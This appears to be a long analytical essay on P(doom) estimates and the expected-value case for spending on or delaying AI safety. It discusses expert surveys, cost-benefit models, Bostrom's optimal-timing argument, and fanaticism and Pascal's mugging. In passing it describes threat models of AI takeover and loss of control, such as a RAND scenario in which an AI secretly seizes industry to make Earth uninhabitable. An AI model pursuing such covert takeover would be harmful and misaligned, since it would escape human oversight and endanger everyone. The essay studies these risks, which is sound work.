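| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The typical expert's estimate of the risk was about eight times the typical superforecaster's, and few people changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the participants' written reasons contained the kind of speculation anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

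Past research favours the superforecasters over the experts, since superforecasters tend to beat specialists at prediction. But they earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, mostly about a world that was changing slowly. The two groups disagree about whether that skill carries over to a technology with no precedent. The tournament is stronger evidence that argument alone does not close the gap between them than it is that either group's estimate is right.

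### What counted as catastrophic in the MIT study

The most quoted figures of 2026 concern a much smaller kind of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

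On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments take no extra measures. The two highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

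"Catastrophic" here means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would meet the financial threshold. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some AI-related harms already exceed that amount every year. This definition makes it less surprising that the experts put false information, a risk that need not kill anyone, at 12.8 percent. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, charts these percentages in an article about extinction, where a reader could easily mistake them for the odds of extinction.

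Adding the 18 figures together would be a mistake too. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. If they were mostly different labels for the same few events, it might be little more than the highest single figure. The categories do overlap, since an AI that helped somebody design a weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures. In the same press release, Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, points out that people would not tolerate a 10 percent risk in nuclear power or aviation. But engineers in those industries can check their estimates against decades of operating records, while these figures are averages of opinion.

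Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are the opinions of specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves. Each specialist rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially anxious. The researchers also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. But those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of numbers are compatible.

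### Who is answering which question

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and reporters began collecting other people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and an October paper, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), as well as Scribner and Herrington.

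| Person | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10 percent | AI kills all humans within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10 percent is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50 percent | Human extinction, no date given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
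| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70 percent | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25 percent | A "catastrophic outcome", no date given | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20 percent | His P(doom), no date given | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99 percent | His P(doom), no date given | Scribner |
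| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01 percent | Human extinction | Herrington |

Hubinger's figure works out at about 1 percent a year, and Williams's at about 33 percent a year, but Williams's assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he also thought there was a four in five chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove nearly all the danger, his overall figure would be about 14 percent, not far from Hubinger's overall figure. Comparing their original numbers directly could therefore exaggerate their disagreement. Amodei's range could include disasters that most people survive, so he may be more or less worried about extinction than Hubinger, who is his employee.

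Some people decline to give a number. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that extinction is "the most likely outcome", which most listeners would take to mean more than 50 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is a different event from extinction, and "meaningful" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

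### The objections

Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they explain why better estimates would be hard to make. A forecaster usually persuades a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as an insurer can, but there are no past events similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass casualties as comparisons, but none of these bears on whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

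When there are no past cases, a forecaster can sometimes rely on theory. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's size to how often it strikes and how much damage it does. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, and no comparable theory exists for either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why records help so little with rare events. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never forecasts below 1 percent. The second overstates every risk below 1 percent, in some cases enormously. Yet their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and by so little that telling the two apart would take about 100 million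 forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

This argument seriously undermines any claim to know that a risk is 1 percent rather than one in a million. It is weaker for higher probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20 percent chance and only one happens, the error is obvious. Track records could therefore expose forecasters who habitually say 20 percent when the risk is 1 percent, but only on questions other than extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over.

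Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and in the AI safety community, which overlaps with the forecasters, a high P(doom) can be a badge of commitment. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for making laws, but it doesn't help measure the risk. Some biases plausibly lower the estimates, since people who earn their living from AI have reasons to think it safe, and most professionals dislike sounding hysterical.

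The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that seemingly precise claims about catastrophe rest on pathways that nobody has examined carefully. It criticizes RAND's extinction study, in which an AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable, and asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't simply build more warheads. RAND's failure to rule out extinction means only that it may be possible. Readers who turn that into a probability such as 5 percent, a common mistake, have made up the number. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in a Scripps News report, objecting that nobody can prove or disprove the extinction claims.

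A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it and might succeed. A forecaster who counts on that could put the risk of extinction close to zero, but a minister who cancelled the deflection programme because of that forecast would raise the risk. P(doom) has the same flaw because it combines the danger with a guess about how well people will respond. Williams's conditional figure is more useful here than most of the others in the table.

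### Why refusing a number does not remove it

Carlsmith knew most of these objections and gave numbers anyway. He thinks that people who try to influence the future are betting on it even if they don't write down the odds, and that a number communicates more than "significant risk". Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 billion. A minister who considers only the money and rejects the measure has acted as if the loss were less than 1 percent likely, even if she never thought about the probability.

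Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay shows why probabilities are useful. They recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15 percent, and they use the story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But the difference came to light because Khan gave a number. If she had called the risk "small", nobody would have learned that she meant 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that her figure is about a thousand times higher than they would associate with optimism, which puts their own idea of an optimist's figure near 0.015 percent. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a conclusion that requires at least a rough comparison of two probabilities.

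Critics of these forecasts have a better argument about legitimacy. They object to governments limiting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify to the public, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using it. An insurer's estimate of 10 percent will hardly change after one more accident, while Hinton's 10 percent for an AI catastrophe could double after one bad incident or halve after a good year. Publishing only the figure hides that difference, and publishing only a word such as "unlikely" hides the figure as well. But governments also owe people reasons when they let companies build systems that may be dangerous, because this exposes people to a risk that many of them would reject.

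An honest estimate would therefore specify the event, the date and what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. It would also include a range and the reasons for it, as Carlsmith's does and most of the numbers in the table don't. Forecasters can build a track record on some parts of such an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, are worth having because they can be checked within a few years. Forecasters could do the same for the middle steps of Carlsmith's chain by predicting how much damage misbehaving AI systems will cause by 2028, or how often developers will discover such behaviour only after release. Good forecasts of these would help a lot in estimating step 4 and somewhat with step 3. They would help much less with step 5, because no one can practise forecasting the permanent defeat of humanity.

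## Weighing catastrophe by expected value

The standard way to use probabilities in a decision is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10. The best-known arguments for giving priority to preventing AI catastrophe multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. But the same method supports some spending on AI safety even if only people alive today count, and governments already use it to make decisions about road barriers and clean air.

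### What removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth

American agencies estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. They ask people directly, or look at what buyers pay for bike helmets and how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would be saved. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

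If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that this is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the cost by paying 5 to 10 percent of their income each year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

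This stretches the evidence, because the prices come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. The figure is still useful as a rough guide. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones uses this as a benchmark, though he admits there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. People could also see hospitals filling up in 2020, whereas an AI catastrophe might give no such warning.

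### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of vaccine research, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

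1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7 percent a year, the highest rate in standard use, leaves $646 billion.

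The package easily passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, in a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Nobody can check this. But even with their cautious values, the package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. The AI part costs at most $10 billion, so it would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at only 1 in 1,000 should still fund the research if it would remove 1.6 percent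 of that risk. The strongest reason to refuse would be believing that the research doesn't work or that companies would do it anyway.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

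The 15.8 percent figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years, that spending comes to about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the model appears to measure the cost in ten-year periods and the value of a life in years, which overstates the return on the spending about tenfold. With consistent units, even the first dollar spent in his main case would yield only about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, it would yield about $4 worth.

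The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore depends on the risk being high, or on early spending being much more effective than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley's case is stronger because they start with cheap measures that hardly anyone has funded.

### What faster growth is worth

AI might also make people much richer, and refusing it would mean giving up those possible gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for them. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

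Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so today's standard of living gets a score of 6. If curvature is 1, every doubling of income adds about 0.7, without limit. If curvature is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and the score stays below 7 however much income grows. Even unlimited wealth would then add only one point, which would not justify taking much risk.

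The table gives the largest chance of extinction that Jones's calculations would justify. Without AI, he assumes that incomes grow 2 percent a year.

| Curvature | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings unlimited income at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
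| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

Jones finds a utility curvature of 1 or less unappealing, because a planner would then accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in exchange for unlimited income. Economists mostly use higher values, and with those, wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few percent.

Longer lives change the result because an extra year of healthy life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discount rate, that alone justifies a risk of 25 percent. The argument for accepting a large risk is therefore stronger when it is based on medical gains than on economic growth.

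*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes in both papers that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. This is a reason to lower the estimated probability of extinction, but it doesn't affect how much risk would be worth taking. A bigger limitation is that the table compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower.

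### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent 30 million of those yearly deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save at least as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.37 percentage points (30 million divided by 8.2 billion).

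Whether a year's delay for safety work saves more lives than it loses depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is. If the risk is 10 percent and the work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point and the delay saves lives on net. If the risk is 2 percent, the same work removes only 0.2 points and the delay loses lives on net. People who disagree only about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about slowing down.

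The threshold also depends on how much longer the people AI saves would live. Many of those who die each year are old. If AI gave each of the 30 million only ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would fall to about 0.09 points. If AI could stop ageing, a death in either group would mean the loss of centuries of life, so counting each death equally would be about right.

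In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. He assumes that superintelligence could provide that advance. The average person has about 40 years left. If nobody aged beyond the health of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

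Those limits apply to a choice between now and never. When people can wait for safety to improve, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting gains little. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn the most by studying the actual system. This plan requires a developer to hold back its most valuable product while its competitors catch up. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects.

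Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. When the AI risk is low, the model justifies waiting another year only if the risk falls by about 2.5 percentage points. With the real number of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.76 points, so the best delays should be longer than Bostrom's.

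A deeper problem is that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Hardly anyone would accept a machine that killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the rest 1,400 years of life. Jones notes that his own model does this too, and that many people instinctively distinguish between the two. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor stand to gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, but extinction would kill all of them.

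In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position "accelerationism" and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than that label suggests, because he counts only the interests of people alive today. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall, and says he has set aside the analysis that counts future people.

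### Adding future generations

The argument from astronomical stakes starts from the total view, which counts every future life equally. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimates that extinction would prevent at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8, or a hundred million, lives.

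Under expected-value reasoning, delay matters very little compared with extinction risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, so lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk. In a 2013 paper, he recommended maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, defined as one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered this as a rule of thumb because preventing catastrophe is not the only thing that matters.

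But waiting also has risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates that engineered pandemics have a 3 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and nuclear war a 0.1 percent chance. If a safe superintelligence could remove those risks, each year without one adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risks of waiting against those of AI and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. Its author adds that selfish actors should accept more, since they also gain from living longer.

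The table compares how far AI extinction risk would have to fall to justify a year's delay.

| Who counts, and what the delay costs | Necessary fall in risk |
|---|---|
| People alive now, if AI would give 30 million dying people ten more years each | 0.09 points |
| People alive now, if AI would save 30 million lives a year | 0.37 points |
| People alive now, if AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
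| People alive now, with Bostrom's constant death rate | Up to 2.5 points |
| All future people, if waiting carries no other danger | 0.0000001 points |
| All future people, if waiting leaves a 3.1 percent risk per century from other causes | 0.03 points |

Once we count other dangers, people who care about the far future and people who care only about the present agree much more than you would expect from the 10^16 figure. They would still disagree about a slowdown that reduced risk by 0.2 percentage points a year.

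Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot base policy on the astronomical argument, because it would justify measures that voters would reject, such as heavy taxes, cuts to medical care and parks, and underground colonies whose residents could never leave, all for tiny reductions in risk. They also think governments have little need for the argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify most of the best measures, and further spending achieves less and less. For example, suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but if better monitoring has already halved the second, they reduce it by only 0.25.

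Shulman and Thornley suggest finding out how much citizens would pay, for the sake of future generations, for shelters that would save few people now but help survivors rebuild. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Their claim that the two approaches reduce existential risk by almost the same amount is convincing for spending on research and monitoring. It is weaker for slowing AI down, which might require large sacrifices from people alive today and is where the thresholds differ by a factor of ten or more.

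### Whether high risk makes prevention less valuable

The astronomical argument assumes that if humanity avoids this catastrophe, it will probably avoid the others. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should therefore put a lower value on reducing it.

Suppose every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and every century humanity survives is equally valuable. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one, or five if the risk is 20 percent. Removing all of this century's risk is worth r × 1/r, so it is worth one century whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.1 percent. With a billion people alive at a time, as in Bostrom's estimate, one century is about a billion lives, which is an enormous good but only a ten-millionth of his 10^16.

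The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk fell to 0.01 percent per century after this century, survivors could expect 10,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth 100 centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 20 percent per century, the same cut would be worth a twentieth of a century. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported.

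AI gives some reason to believe that the risk of catastrophe could fall and stay low. If people have to solve misalignment only once, the risk could fall sharply afterwards, and Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. But the same technology might make new weapons easier to build, and someone could always train another system badly. Keeping the risk at 0.01 percent for thousands of centuries also requires the sort of lasting stability that a permanent regime would need. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could achieve that.

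Even someone who gave the hypothesis a 1 percent chance would value that one-point cut at about one century, some 20 times more than if they ruled the hypothesis out. Most of that value would come from a possibility they considered very unlikely, which many people find a bad basis for a decision. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, since they count only the next few decades. In *High risk low reward*, his summary of the paper, Thorstad also accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable.

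### Discounting the future

Discounting also reduces the stakes. At 3 percent a year, a billion years of equal annual value are worth only about 33 times as much as one year, so the distant future hardly counts.

Two reasons for discounting future costs do not make a future death less bad. Money can earn interest, so a government that expects to pay for something in 2050 can set aside less now. People may also be richer later and value an extra dollar less. Discounting the deaths themselves requires caring less about people simply because they live later. At 1 percent a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. That ratio is very hard to defend, though many people do care more about their grandchildren than about strangers in the year 3000.

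A better reason to give less weight to the far future is that it might never arrive. Thorstad's calculation already includes this possibility, and he notes that it reduces the need for more controversial kinds of discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that expecting extinction also gives people a reason to consume now instead of investing, and this impatience can weaken the incentive to prevent extinction. For example, a person who expects the world to end in 2040 has less reason to pay for anything that takes until 2050 to work.

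Caring more about the future doesn't always make people more cautious. With a utility curvature of 2 and unlimited income from AI, Jones finds that lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit every later generation too. But the 91 percent assumes that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. If the number of births stays fixed instead, the acceptable chance is at most 50 percent. Both figures also compare a risky AI now with no AI ever. Someone who cared that much about the future would have strong reason to wait for a safer system if waiting could produce one.

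### The trouble with "acceptable"

Bostrom's rule treats all outcomes that avoid catastrophe alike. Suppose one policy raises the chance of an acceptable future from 80 to 81 percent, while another leaves the chance at 80 percent but makes the acceptable future twice as good. The rule favours the first policy, but the second has far higher expected value. MacAskill argues in "Better Futures" that a surviving civilisation may achieve only a small part of what it could, which makes policies like the second important.

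Defenders of the rule can answer that extinction is final, while a mediocre civilisation can improve later. That is a good reply only if people don't lock in mediocre values early. It is also easier to tell whether a policy makes extinction less likely than whether it will make the world better in ten thousand years.

Since Bostrom counts permanently flawed futures as existential catastrophes, his rule may already cover much of what MacAskill worries about. But anyone applying the rule would have to decide how good a future must be to not count as a catastrophe, and people who agree that extinction is terrible disagree a great deal about that.

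## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

Multiplying value by probability gives sensible answers about road barriers but strange ones when the probability is minute and the stakes are as large as Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Suppose a lifeguard can either save five drowning swimmers or press a button that has a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing human extinction. Pressing the button saves ten lives on average, so a lifeguard who maximises expected value presses it and lets the swimmers drown, even though the button will almost certainly do nothing.

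Any outcome with a nonzero probability, however small, can dominate an expected value calculation if the stakes are large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the case of a donor with $2,000. The money would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or it could pay for research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy minds. If the research has any chance of succeeding, even 1 in 10^100, it has the higher expected value.

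### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the best-known case in a 2007 blog post. The mugger in his version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) rewrites the case as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and uses arithmetic to persuade his victim instead.

In this story, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him tomorrow in extra days of life, using magic powers he claims to have. Pascal values happy days without limit and thinks two are exactly twice as good as one. He puts the chance that the man has such powers and would keep any promise he made at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days,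 and he would give up only one, so he hands over his wallet.

An obvious reply is that larger promises are less believable. Pascal says this early in the dialogue, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reply. If the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. Pascal loses this defence when he agrees to a single probability that covers every promise, however large.

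The reply works well against muggers, because a liar can make a promise as big as he likes. It works less well when nobody is promising anything. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives comes from how long the Earth should stay habitable, and it is no less credible because somebody would profit from it. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer in a pub. Rather than promising anything, he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

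### From a certainty to a long shot

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough value beats any certain modest good. Wilkinson defends it without assuming expected value, and his first argument is a chain of trades. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use the same chain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, though they find fanaticism implausible and don't endorse it. They show that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down some trades that look excellent or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

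Suppose someone can save one life for certain. She can give this up for a 99 percent chance of saving ten, which looks like a good trade. She can then keep making similar trades, each time reducing her chance by 1 percent of its current level and multiplying the number of lives she might save by ten.

| Trades made | Lives saved if it works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 percent |
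| 1 | 10 | 99 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 98 percent |
| 10 | 10^10 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37 percent |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.004 percent |

If every trade is an improvement, and if improvements add up, the last row must be better than the first. Yet she has given up a guaranteed rescue for a chance of about 1 in 23,000, and more trades would make that chance arbitrarily small. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, a dying man who has been granted one extra year of life makes 50,000 trades with the devil. He ends up with less than one chance in 10^21 of a very long life, and dies that night.

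The prizes in the table soon become physically absurd. After only 16 trades, the prize is 10^16 lives and the chance of success is still 85 percent. The prize therefore reaches the number of lives the Earth could support long before the probability gets small. A defender can answer that the universe might be far larger than it seems, or that a good theory should handle imaginary cases too. Both answers are fair, but they make the argument more useful for testing theories than for guiding spending.

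Intuition is also unreliable about very small probabilities. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, or considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. People who treat 1 percent as zero will find it absurd to act on 0.004 percent.

### What it costs to stop

One way to stop the trades is to put a ceiling on value, so that eventually a tenfold larger prize is hardly any better. This is plausible for money, and Jones's calculations with a curvature of 2 already include such a ceiling. It is less plausible for lives, because the billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas give an example with a fair coin. If 10^10 happy years are already close to the ceiling, a gamble that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails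 is better than one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails.

A ceiling on value also makes present choices depend on the distant past. If past happiness had already brought the world near the ceiling, helping people now would add almost no value, so a donor would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A limit on how bad a future can be would be even harder to accept, because once a future contained enough misery, another trillion suffering beings would hardly matter.

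Another way to stop is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in 1714. But any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different possible decades, each with a probability far below any threshold, and it would be silly to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties. But then a chance of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of saving one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. The repaired rule also still allows long shots, since with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize beats any certain good.

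Someone could also refuse one of the trades without giving a general reason, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is harder than it looks. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version saves 10,000, except that once in every hundred wins it saves only 999. That is clearly better, because at worst one fewer person lives. Each further change multiplies the number saved in the good case by ten and lowers the number saved in the bad case by one. After a thousand changes, the bad case saves nobody, and the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people. Anyone who accepts each small change has therefore accepted a 1 percent cut in the probability of saving anyone.

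The last option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each trade can lead to a better position than the one before even though the first position is better than the last. A person with such preferences would pay a small fee for each trade and another to return to the start, and could repeat this cycle until they had no money left.

Fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one life to the average, so the average is infinite, and the ticket is better than any prize it can pay out. Someone who won a billion lives should therefore trade them for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view implies that some gamble is better than all of its possible outcomes, unless the view gives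 up an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, so they would have to put the infinite reward promised by a very doubtful religion ahead of curing malaria.

The same problem affects disasters. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the principle in both directions, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is even worse. A planner who accepted this would let a million people die in an epidemic that was sure to happen in order to remove a 1 in 10^20 chance of a bad enough s-risk. This is the purest form of the claim that the worst case should dominate planning, and few professional planners would follow it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, nevertheless argues that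 the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in full generality.

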